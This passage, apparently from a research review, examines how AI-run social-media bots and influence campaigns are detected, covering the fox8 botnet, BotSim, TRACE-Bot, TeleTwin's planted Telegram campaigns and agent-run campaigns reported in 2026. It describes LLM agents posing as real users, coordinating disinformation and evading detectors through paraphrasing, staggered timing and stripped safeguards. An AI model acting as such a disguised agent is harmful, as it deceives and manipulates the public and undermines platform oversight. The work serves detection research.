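When ChatGPT declined a request in 2023, it typically returned a standard message describing itself as an AI language model. A program that posts whatever the model returns will post the refusal too. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" in posts from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand. About 76% probably belonged to people quoting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers, and the rest looked like bots.

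Some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. These looked like news outlets but took all their articles from established media. The three domains were registered within two days in February 2023 and shared an IP address. The sites also prompted visitors to install suspicious software. The fox8 dataset consists of the 1,140 accounts that had posted both the telltale phrase and a link to one of these sites.

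The botnet's recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed the use of a language model. About 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful or hateful, and 12% came from requests the model could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Harmless requests seldom trigger a refusal, so these tweets probably make the botnet's output look more abusive than it was.

Every account in the dataset had leaked at least once, so fox8 is a sample of careless operation. An operator could have avoided the search by blocking any post that contained the phrase, or by using an open-weight model that does not refuse. Yang and Menczer expected later operators to do both, and thought fox8 was probably a small part of a much larger problem. An operator who didn't filter out the phrase may also have been less careful about schedules and links between accounts, so the botnet could be unusually easy to detect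 in other ways.

### Convincing alone, conspicuous together

Individually, the accounts looked fairly ordinary. They averaged 74 followers, some posted selfies stolen from other sites, and most were more than seven years old. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites.

The accounts were much stranger as a group than individually. On average, each followed 13.4 others in the botnet and was followed by 13.7, with little variation. Follower counts normally vary far more, so Yang and Menczer concluded that somebody had engineered the network. The accounts were also about twelve times as likely to reply to one another as the other accounts that had posted the phrase were. The botnet accounts' activity clustered around a mixture of 26% original posts, 36% replies and 38% retweets, whereas genuine users' mixtures varied widely.

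Botometer, which looks at accounts individually, detected almost none of them. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed.

AI-text detectors did little better. GPTZero, a commercial tool, gave nearly every tweet a near-zero probability of being AI-written, even the leaked refusals. OpenAI's detector recognised the refusals but gave the other tweets scores across its whole range. When Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account, they separated fox8 accounts from genuine users with an F1 of 84%, using a threshold they had chosen on the same accounts.

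Yang and Menczer then applied this threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815, or 41%. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that seemed suspicious. Many of the 250 had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above 60 out of 100. OpenAI later withdrew the detector because it was unreliable.

### Why fox8 is an easy benchmark

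Methods that compare accounts with one another have since achieved almost perfect scores on fox8. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested three of them alongside their own behaviour-change method. The table shows their F1 scores on fox8 and their average scores on the 32 state campaigns.

| Method | fox8 | State campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 99% | 76% |
| Shared retweets | 99% | 53% |
| Behaviour change | 94% | 88% |
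| Hashtags | 34% | 56% |

The two best methods on fox8 scored 23 and 46 points lower on the state campaigns. Ariyarathne and colleagues attribute the drop to the botnet's similar content and distinctive posting times, and to the state campaigns' wider range of tactics. The hashtag method did badly on fox8 because it found only 21% of the bots, although every account it flagged was a bot.

The choice of control accounts probably explains part of the gap. Yang and Menczer took 285 human accounts from each of four older datasets, with tweets collected years before ChatGPT. Someone whose tweets date from 2018 cannot have retweeted a post from 2023 or posted at the same moment as a fox8 account. People from four unrelated datasets also had little reason to retweet the same material as one another. The controls for the state campaigns, by contrast, had discussed the same topics as the trolls in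 the same period.

A score of 99% on fox8 therefore shows that a method can pick out a tightly coordinated botnet from mostly unrelated people who tweeted years earlier. Scores on state campaigns better indicate how a method would perform on harder cases.

### BotSim, a botnet that never went online

Releasing a thousand disguised bots onto a real platform to test detection would be unethical, so Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated a platform in *BotSim*. They collected a year of activity by 1,907 real users in six news subreddits and added 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics while discussing other news as cover.

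These accounts were closer to being AI-operated than fox8's. The model broke the task into actions, browsed the simulated subreddits and chose which posts to answer. To disguise the accounts, Qiao and colleagues also based their statistics, such as posting frequency and the ratio of posts to comments, on real users' figures.

Eleven existing detection methods performed poorly, even though the researchers trained them on part of the new data. A random forest using account metadata was 76% accurate, compared with 85% on TwiBot-20, an older set of Twitter accounts. Labeling every account human would have been 66% accurate, since about two-thirds of the BotSim accounts were human. The F1 score of a neural network that combined text with metadata fell from 87% on TwiBot-20 to 31% on the BotSim data.

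Methods that examined who replied to whom did better, with the best reaching 90% accuracy, but they benefited from a flaw in the simulation. The real users' comments had been recorded beforehand, so no human ever replied to a bot, and a detector could learn to spot bots by the lack of human replies. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links to imitate people replying to bots, performance declined at first.

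Simulated bots may also differ from real ones in unintended ways. Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, found that the language and networks of their own simulated bots differed from those of real bots and real people. BotSim's results are good evidence that older detectors can fail on accounts run by a language model, but weaker evidence that a detector that succeeds on BotSim would succeed on a real platform.

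### What TRACE-Bot reads

Fox8 and BotSim supplied the test data for *TRACE-Bot*, the detector that looks for repetitive sequences of actions. It combines three kinds of input.

One input is the profile, including the account's name, description, location, creation date, follower counts, verification status and privacy settings. GPT-2, an open language model from 2019, converts the written parts into numbers that represent their meaning and style.

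The system also writes the account's sequence of actions as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It compresses the string and records the compressed length and the ratio of that length to the original length. The compressed length depends on how much the account has posted as well as how repetitive the sequence is.

For the last input, the system runs two AI-text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, on every tweet. Both use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, because AI-written text tends to use more predictable words. The system summarises each account's scores by their average, spread, highest and lowest values, and the share above a threshold. A small neural network processes these numbers together with the action data and the numerical parts of the profile, and a final classifier combines the result with GPT-2's output.

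### Most of the accuracy comes from profiles

The complete system was 98.5% accurate on fox8 and 97.5% on BotSim. It misclassified about seven of the 456 accounts in the fox8 test set, compared with nine for the next-best detector. Its lead on BotSim was half a percentage point, which is smaller than the difference of more than a point between two reported runs of TRACE-Bot with the same data split.

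Its developers also removed inputs to see which ones mattered. These are the F1 scores:

| Inputs | fox8 | BotSim |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Actions only | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| AI-text scores only | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Actions and AI-text scores | 92.7% | 78.5% |

A classifier using only profile data matched the full system on fox8 and beat it on BotSim. The compressed sequences and AI-text scores contain some information, but adding them to the profile data brought no measurable improvement.

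Detectors that do well on fox8 may not be campaign-agnostic, because most of the bots' profile descriptions mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchains. The account used to illustrate TRACE-Bot, "BTC Hope", had a description full of crypto hashtags, and the system classified it as a bot with near certainty from the profile text alone. A classifier could achieve much of that by learning the vocabulary of one promotion, which wouldn't help it detect a network of fake football fans. The human profiles were also years older, so any field that Twitter had since started filling in differently could have separated the two groups.

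The BotSim result probably has another cause. Qiao and colleagues' metadata detectors used only numerical data and did much worse than TRACE-Bot's profile input, which also includes text. Real people wrote the names and descriptions of the human accounts, while a language model wrote those of the bots. GPT-2 may have learned to recognise the model's writing. That would be a real clue to AI use, but an operator could remove it by buying old accounts or generating the descriptions with a different model.

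A better argument for relying on profiles is that some of an account's history is hard to fake. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained a classifier on account age, follower counts and similar data from 2,432 older Twitter accounts. It reached an AUC of 97.7%, compared with 83.0% for text features, and rewriting the bots' tweets left its AUC essentially unchanged. But 46% of the humans in that dataset had verified accounts, compared with 1% of the bots, and the bots' accounts were almost three years newer on average. Most of fox8's accounts were over seven years old, so their age would have made them look more human.

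### No unfamiliar operator, no unfamiliar model

TRACE-Bot was trained on a random 60% of each dataset, tuned on another 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. The training set therefore included hundreds of bots from the same botnet as the fox8 bots in the test set. The BotSim bots all used the same model and had the same task. No test set came from an operator or a model that was absent from the training data.

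The other robustness tests do not fill this gap because they varied the amount of training data and the proportion of bots in it, but only within one dataset at a time. With only a tenth of the training labels, the system reached an F1 of 90% on fox8, which suggests that the accounts were very similar.

On this evidence, TRACE-Bot has learned to recognise two particular botnets, one with text written by ChatGPT in early 2023 and the other with text written by GPT-4o-mini in 2024. Its published tests don't show whether it has also learned something more general. Training on either dataset and testing on the other would begin to test this, although one dataset is from Twitter and the other from Reddit, so their profiles contain different fields.

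### Why short posts are hard to classify

TRACE-Bot's AI-text scores were meant to provide a general clue, since every account run by a language model posts text which that model wrote. But social-media posts are short, which makes AI-written text hard to identify.

Many AI-text detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text (tokens are words or pieces of words). An average over a few tokens varies more than one over hundreds, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than a thousand to come up 70% heads. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when somebody sets a detector's threshold on long texts and applies it to short ones. If human texts have the same average score at every length, then

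false-positive rate at length *n* = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n* / *n*₀))

Here *n*₀ is the length used to set the threshold, *z* is the threshold's distance from the human average in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 1% false-positive rate at 200 tokens, *z* is 2.33. At 50 tokens, the square root is one half, so the threshold is 1.16 standard deviations above the average and the detector wrongly flags about 12% of human texts.

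The same happened with Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models. A threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29% of them at 10 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the false-positive rate back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of AI texts at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore recommend giving no verdict when a text is too short. They tested encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, along with AI versions from two older open-weight models, so the rates could differ for tweets from a current model.

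Fast-DetectGPT, one of the two detectors inside TRACE-Bot, has the same weakness. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that its recall fell from 72% to 32% on texts shortened to 50 words, while it still wrongly flagged about 1% of human texts. Another detector, RADAR, appeared to improve on short texts only because it also flagged 61% of the human ones.

### Training on imitations of real users

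A detector trained on short posts can do better, at least on posts like its training examples. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Each model received the thread to answer, a description of the user, and in some cases the user's past replies in similar threads, and wrote a message about as long as the real one. The researchers also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks unless the user had used them before.

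Their best classifiers reached an AUC of 96–97% on messages from users who were not in the training data. They then tested the classifiers on fox8, which came from a different platform, operator and language model, a kind of test that TRACE-Bot lacks. The AUC fell to 71–72%. Fast-DetectGPT scored 54% on the same tweets, hardly better than guessing. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) similarly found that detectors did very well on the collection they were trained on and much worse on new subjects and new models.

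The AUC of 72% may slightly understate the classifiers' performance, because Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT had written every fox8 tweet. It also applies to single posts, whereas a platform can examine hundreds from the same account. If an account's scores were independent and normally distributed, averaging ten posts would raise the AUC from 72% to about 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because a person whose writing resembles AI text will keep writing that way. Averaging is still a sensible way to use a weak clue, and Trokhymovych and colleagues do it to classify users.

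Language models may also become better detectors. When Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the text of accounts from BotSim, it classified only 39% correctly without examples and 71% with five. Two years later, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reported that the strongest models can recognise whether a human or an AI wrote a single text. This may not work for a ten-word reply, because a person and a model might write such a short post the same way.

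Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show who controls an account. Such text has become much more common on social media since 2022, and the detector could not distinguish a shopkeeper who posts announcements drafted by a language model from a bot using the same model.

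## AI-written campaigns planted in real Telegram data

A campaign still has a message that several accounts repeat, even if their AI-written text does not show who controls them. To test whether a detector can find that repetition after a model has reworded every post, researchers need campaigns whose members they know for certain. Lists of removed accounts are a poor source because they contain only accounts that a platform could already catch.

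Telegram's public channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. The company moderates little and publishes no data on removed channels, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, had a language model write campaigns and inserted them into a stored copy of real Telegram data. They posted nothing on Telegram itself.

### Ten false channels among 195 real ones

The real data consist of 1,074,018 English and Russian messages that 195 channels published between March and August 2025. About a fifth concerned the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers first followed forwarding links from six known channels. These links led mainly to pro-Russian and "alternative geopolitics" channels, so the researchers then searched for other perspectives. Israeli channels remained scarce because the large ones publish in Hebrew.

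A typical planted campaign had ten channels, each with the title, description and style of a real one. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel in response to that day's real headlines. It also wrote four posts a day that spread the campaign's message. All the messages were fictional. Some named an invented organisation, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys. Others were vague rumours, for example that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

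The researchers tested 20 campaign set-ups and generated each one three times, with new text and different channels to imitate. In some set-ups, all the channels posted the same text. In others, each posted its own paraphrase, half wrote in Russian and half in English, or each restated the claim in the voice of the channel it imitated. The channels posted either within five minutes of one another or over six hours. The researchers also varied the number of channels (5, 10 or 20), whether the posts included a shared link, and the period, which was either a calm fortnight in July or the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war in June. In two set-ups, the message appeared once a day instead of four times.

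### Five ways to link two channels

Each of the five detectors looks for a different kind of match between channels:

- identical text within an hour;
- the same link within an hour;
- posts in the same two-minute intervals, more often than the channels' activity would predict;
- similar words and two-word phrases within six hours, with rare words counting for more;
- similar meaning within six hours.

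The last of these, semantic similarity, uses a small language model to turn each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in Russian and the other in English. Two posts match if the similarity of their lists is at least 0.85, where 1 is the maximum.

A simple count of matches put large news channels at the top, because they cover the same events and inevitably publish many similar posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore adjusted for how much each channel posts:

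tie between two channels = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by one × posts by the other)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. If two channels each publish 98 posts in a week and 28 of them match, their tie is 28/98, or 0.29. A channel with five such partners scores 1.43.

### What rewording removes

The table gives the AUC for a selection of the campaigns, where 50% is again no better than guessing.

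| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Synchrony | Word overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 100% | 51% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 41% | 49% | 95% | 86% | 100% |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 41% | 49% | 43% | 88% | 100% |
| The same, with a shared link | 45% | 100% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| The same without a link, in two languages | 44% | 49% | 49% | 91% | 100% |
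| Paraphrased, over six hours, five channels | 42% | 49% | 43% | 63% | 100% |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, during the war | 39% | 50% | 48% | 81% | 100% |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, vague rumour | 43% | 49% | 46% | 74% | 100% |
| The same, once a day | 42% | 51% | 44% | 75% | 94% |
| In each channel's own voice, vague rumour, once a day | 42% | 49% | 54% | 87% | 87% |

The identical-text, shared-link and synchrony signals each worked only when the campaign left that trace. Real channels sometimes post identical text, but the paraphrased campaigns hardly ever did. This put the campaign channels near the bottom of the ranking, which is why some scores are below 50%.

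Word overlap remained partly effective after paraphrasing, helped by the invented names, which few real posts contained. It did worse on vague rumours and on small campaigns. Its AUC was 95% for campaigns of 20 channels but 63% for campaigns of five. A channel in a five-channel campaign has only four partners, so the fifth tie in its score has to come from a real channel.

Semantic similarity had an AUC of 100%, after rounding, in all 18 set-ups with four messages a day. In the least favourable of these, 87% of the top ten channels belonged to the campaign. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), a study of Korean news comments, also found that meaning survives rewording. It used GPT-5 models to paraphrase 1,000 comments so thoroughly that the paraphrases shared almost no phrases with the originals. A classifier of the attitudes in the comments had a macro-F1 of 84% on the originals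 and 81–85% on the paraphrases.

The perfect scores may partly reflect how Antonakaki and Ioannidis made the campaigns. One model wrote every channel's ordinary posts in response to the same headlines, most of them from Russian state outlets, so those posts may have resembled one another too. The ordinary posts can't explain the whole result, because the scores fell when the channels posted the message less often but made the same number of ordinary posts. A control campaign with ordinary posts and no message would show how much the ordinary posts contributed.

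### One message a day

At one message a day, the semantic detector still had an AUC of 94% for paraphrases and 87% for messages in each channel's own voice. But an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found on average one campaign channel with paraphrases, and usually none with messages in the channels' own voices.

The two kinds of figure are compatible because real channels far outnumbered planted ones. With 195 real channels, an AUC of 94% means that about 12 of them outscore the average campaign channel, and an AUC of 87% means that about 25 do, so real channels can fill the top ten in either case.

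The formula for ties explains most of the drop. Suppose each campaign message matches one post in each partner channel and the ordinary posts match nothing. A channel with four campaign messages among its 14 daily posts then scores 1.43, as in the earlier example, while a channel with one among 11 scores 0.45. In the first week of July, the real channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis later simulated had a median score of 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. A quiet campaign channel therefore scores about the same as one of the more repetitive real channels.

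### Whose channels the detector flags by mistake

To compare false alarms, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's threshold just low enough to catch 80% of a campaign's channels. At these thresholds, the semantic detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for campaigns with four messages a day, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign written in each channel's own voice. That 16.6% is about 32 real channels for every eight planted ones it caught, so only one flag in five would be correct.

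These errors fell very unevenly across political perspectives:

| Real channels | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Iranian and allied | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The channels most likely to be flagged were those that relay the same news agencies or repeat one another. A platform that removed every flagged channel would silence some political communities far more than others, even if nobody designed the detector to consider politics.

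The pattern also depends on the detector. During the war, the word-overlap detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), compared with 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, neither the 0% nor the 62.5% is precise. But the reversal suggests that auditing one detector in a calm month would not show which groups another detector will flag in a crisis.

A different definition of chance might reduce these errors. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares four such definitions. One assumes that each account reacts to an item at times typical of everyone who reacted to it, so two channels that repeat a breaking story at the same moment do not look suspicious for that reason alone. On 26 labelled state campaigns, the choice of definition changed how detectable most kinds of coordination appeared. Nobody has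 applied this correction to the Telegram campaigns.

### Adding up uncertain verdicts

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) presents a method for detecting campaigns that are hard to see in single posts. The method estimates whether each message is AI-written, then combines these estimates by user, time window and topic.

An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a detector flags 5% of human posts and 40% of AI-written ones, and people write 1,000 posts about an election rumour in an hour. It will flag about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of about seven. If a campaign wrote 60 of the 1,000 posts, the expected number rises to 71, three standard deviations above normal. The increase is detectable even though people wrote 47 of the 71 flagged posts. An analyst would then know which hour and topic to examine, but not which accounts to remove.

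Grimme used GPT to write messages and embedded them in real streams of posts. Of the message detectors compared, RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, performed best. The combined method recovered clear patterns of small, synthetic AI-written campaigns. When Grimme applied it to data from the 2024 US presidential election, it showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content and of coordinated activity.

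The election result is harder to interpret because nobody knows which posts came from campaigns. A steady rate of false alarms would not by itself produce an increase, but the rate could have risen if posts became shorter or their subjects changed as the election approached. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, works best on full sentences and more than 100 words, and most social-media posts are shorter. Genuine supporters may also have started using AI to write their posts.

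Some AI-run activity certainly took place during that election. The reply network that Linvill and Warren documented on X had produced more than 130,000 posts since January 2024. Known accounts like these would make a good test of the method because they came from a real operator rather than a researcher's own prompts.

### What a campaign still has to repeat

Schoch and colleagues explained that paid workers copy messages to save effort, a reason that doesn't apply when a language model writes them. But they also pointed out that every campaign has to coordinate its messages, and the semantic detector's results on the louder campaigns support this. A campaign that wants many people to hear a claim has to keep making it.

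Whether an analyst can find the repetition depends on how strong it is and how many accounts take part. Iannucci and colleagues treat this as a search for a small block of unusually high scores in a table that compares every account with every other. If *k* of *n* accounts coordinate, a search of all possible groups can detect that a group exists when the signal exceeds about

2 × √(ln(*n* / *k*) / (*k* − 1))

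The signal is the amount by which the average coordinating pair exceeds chance, in standard deviations. By the formula, the signal needed is 1.92 for five planted channels among 195 real ones, 1.16 for ten and 0.71 for twenty. The formula is exact only for very large populations, but the word-overlap detector also did better on larger campaigns, with an AUC of 63% for five channels, 88% for ten and 95% for twenty. If the signal is below about 70% of these values, no method can reliably detect that such a group exists, however much computing power it has. Searching all possible groups also quickly becomes impractical, and faster methods need a larger group or a stronger signal.

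Combining *M* independent signals of equal strength lowers the strength required of each by a factor of √*M*, so using four signals halves it. In the staggered, reworded campaigns on Telegram, however, several signals had no strength, and adding an uninformative signal to a useful one only adds noise.

Finding a tight cluster also does not show that a method has found a campaign. Iannucci and colleagues' search methods returned groups that were significantly denser than chance in nearly every kind of activity, even where they failed to recover the campaign. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* linked real tweets with a semantic similarity of at least 0.9 and found 14,213 campaign tweets under the hashtag #StopTheSteal and 11,905 under #Plandemic. But people who sincerely believed the claims could have repeated the same slogans, and similarity alone cannot distinguish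 them from an organised campaign.

The older detectors still have some use. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found real coordinated campaigns that relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting. But methods that look for these traces will mostly find campaigns that leave them, so this finding does not show how common campaigns without them are.

### The same campaigns inside a simulation

The "twin" in TeleTwin is a simulated version of this part of Telegram. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built it as a second place to plant campaigns, where other channels could react to them. Qwen2.5-72B, which also wrote the campaigns, runs 100 of the simulated channels. Each of these takes its style examples, language, posting rate and forwarding habits from a real channel's history up to May 2025. Another 20 channels, which belong to states and state media, replay their real messages. Every simulated hour,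 the model takes a feed of recent posts for each active channel and outputs what that channel will write and forward.

The twin reproduced some events that the researchers had withheld from it. From June to August 2025, its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated with the real number at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. On the first day of the Iran–Israel war, it doubled its output on the subject without instruction, although real channels increased theirs more than tenfold. But 52% of its posts were about the conflict, compared with 27% of real ones, and a classifier could distinguish its posts from real ones with an AUC of 96%.

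When the researchers planted campaigns in the twin, every detector failed. The semantic detector's AUC was 57–61%. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels, compared with 96 if channels were flagged at random.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute most of this to the background activity. With no campaign present, the median semantic score was 6.1 in the twin, about 40 times the 0.14 in the real data. A typical simulated channel thus had more than one match per post with each of its five closest neighbours. One model wrote all the simulated channels in response to the same news, so their ordinary activity already looked like a campaign.

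The campaign channels in the twin also published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, alongside the same four messages. By the same arithmetic, their campaign messages alone would give them a score of about 0.40, slightly less than the quiet campaigns in the real data, so they might have been hard to find even among real channels. The uniform background is still the larger problem, but the experiment doesn't measure its effect separately.

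The twin revealed a problem that could not arise in the real data, because real channels cannot react to posts that were never published. When campaign posts appeared in other channels' feeds, between 10 and 15 of those channels wrote their own posts repeating the claim. None did so in runs where they could not see the campaign posts. The semantic detector flagged several of these persuaded channels. An analyst would need other evidence, such as account history or who influenced whom, to distinguish them from the campaign's own members.

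### Ten agents with a common goal

Antonakaki and Ioannidis decided in advance how their campaigns would coordinate. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would start coordinating by themselves. They simulated a network similar to X with 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were assigned to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real people. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

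The campaign agents worked under three arrangements. In the first they knew only the goal, in the second they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they reviewed results and agreed on a strategy every five rounds. The researchers ran three simulations of each arrangement, each lasting 50 rounds.

| Trace | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
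| Re-shares that went to other campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | |
| Possible links within the group that agents used | 74% | 89% | 89% | |
| Similarity of posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Even agents that knew only the goal directed 82% of their re-shares to one another, compared with about 18% if they had chosen at random among the other 49 agents. They could do this without knowing who their teammates were because only campaign agents knew the hashtag at the start, so anyone looking for posts to promote would find theirs.

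Telling agents who their teammates were increased coordination nearly as much as joint planning did. Orlando and colleagues consider this emergent because, they say, no agent received explicit guidelines for coordinating. But according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also contained explicit instructions for coordination, so the experiment cannot show that knowing the names was enough. The results for agents given only a common goal are better evidence that agents coordinate without being told to.

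The similarity of the posts is limited evidence of coordination, because all ten campaign agents had the same model, task, candidate and hashtag, while the ordinary agents had different personal profiles. Ten sincere supporters of one candidate, simulated with the same model, might have written posts that were nearly as similar, but the study did not include such a group. It also did not run a detector. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that with only ten campaign agents and 50 rounds, most of those agents would have had time to interact with one another even without coordinating.

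### How much to trust a simulated crowd

The uniformity that ruined detection in the twin is a known weakness of such simulations. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agents can vary less than people, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that diversity comparable to a real population's is a critical test of a simulation's validity. Many studies do not check this diversity. They often only ask people whether the output is plausible or compare overall statistics, according to *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026). Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested imitations of X users in English and German and likewise concluded that researchers should measure a simulation's realism against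 the setting they built it for.

A campaign is harder to detect in a simulation than in reality if the simulated public is too uniform, as in the twin. It can be easier to detect if only the campaign agents share a prompt and a task, as in Orlando and colleagues' study, because that may make the campaign more distinctive than a real one. A false-positive rate measured in either simulation would be a poor guide to the rate among real users.

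Planting campaigns among real posts avoids the first problem, which makes the Telegram comparison between detectors the strongest result of these studies. The comparison keeps the real channels fixed and changes one property of the campaign at a time. The exact scores are less certain because the planted channels had only two weeks of history, one model wrote them all, no operator adjusted them in response to events, and real readers could not reply to them.

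The uniform background could also become more realistic if people let language models write more of their posts. Moltbook, the network for AI agents, gives an early idea of what that background might look like. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked there for duplicate posts, matching posting times, serial names and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of these signs of a common operator. Nobody can tell how many of them actually shared an operator, because there is no list of who runs which agent.

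## The agent-run campaigns reported in 2026

Antonakaki and Ioannidis knew which Telegram channels belonged to their campaigns because they had planted them. Outsiders' knowledge of campaigns that AI agents have run on real platforms depends on what officials, companies and journalists disclose. In September 2026, the New York Times published an investigation into several such campaigns, which US officials and security experts had traced to state-backed groups in Iran and China and to two private Israeli firms. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the campaigns involved thousands of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok.

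An agent here is a language model connected to software so it can use apps and finish tasks without a prompt for every step. The operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models and used them to build hundreds of agents, which opened accounts, filled in the profiles, posted about politics and coordinated their messages. Edelson (2026), in the Hebrew article *"Disturbing and Especially Dangerous"*, adds that the operators had removed the models' safeguards and that the agents also replied to other users. By this description, the accounts were fully AI-operated, unlike those of the earlier fox8 botnet. US officials considered this one of the first campaigns in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage.

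The officials said who was behind the campaigns, but not how anyone first noticed the accounts. If a platform spotted them from their behaviour, that would be some evidence that a detector could find such accounts. It would not be if an intelligence service found them by reading the operators' messages.

### Two versions of IntelEye

The Israeli case is the most detailed. IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to the investigation, the company used agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to run about 1,000 fake accounts and manipulate debate about Israel's 2026 election. Some of the content supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposed him.

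IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company was studying how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, to improve detection. Sellek said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement with posts, without much success.

The two versions differ mainly on the campaign's purpose. Commenting on both sides is consistent with either version, because a researcher might do it as a test, and a firm might do it to serve several clients or inflame the debate. Even in IntelEye's version, the company released disguised bots among real users, which Qiao and colleagues had built a simulated platform to avoid. If that version is true, IntelEye would also have a list of about 1,000 real accounts known to be AI-operated, which academic researchers lack. Releasing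 that list with the agents' instructions would support the company's version and let researchers test detectors on the accounts.

Sellek's version also qualifies the claim that agents handled every stage, since IntelEye bought its accounts ready-made. Such accounts are plentiful. Meta's H2 report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to store until they looked old enough to use. A bought account's age shows only when the supplier created it, so it doesn't help identify who runs the account now.

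The purchase might still leave a trace if the account has old posts, because its behaviour may change abruptly when the agents take over, the kind of change Ariyarathne and colleagues measured. A dormant account has no earlier behaviour to compare. A coordination network that connects accounts commenting on the same posts might work better, because it could link Netanyahu's supposed supporters and opponents if the agents sent both to the same posts. The 2024 Twitter detector would be a poor fit, since it relies heavily on retweets and mentions and was not designed for accounts that mostly comment.

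Nobody has explained what happened to the other 9,000 accounts. The platforms may have blocked them, in which case their defences stopped nine in ten, or the seller may have delivered accounts that no longer worked.

### Mothers and children

Meta's August report describes another Israeli operation, the for-hire network whose automated accounts posted AI-written comments to boost its main accounts. Meta removed 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts and four Pages. It believes the operators worked for several clients. Meta names no company and does not list Israel among the target countries, so nothing in the report connects this network to IntelEye.

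The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations or activists. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts. Meta does not report that a language model chose the targets or planned the campaigns.

The subject and political side varied by country. The network posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and spread anti-Muslim messages in France, Britain and Australia. It also aimed a small cluster of bots at New York's mayoral campaign. Its tactics stayed the same throughout. A detector trained on the French accounts' vocabulary would be little use in Angola, but one that flagged groups of accounts repeatedly commenting on the same few Pages might work in both countries. Among the 2026 cases, this is the best example of behavior that stayed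 the same across campaigns, although people probably chose it and could choose another.

### The Iranian meme accounts

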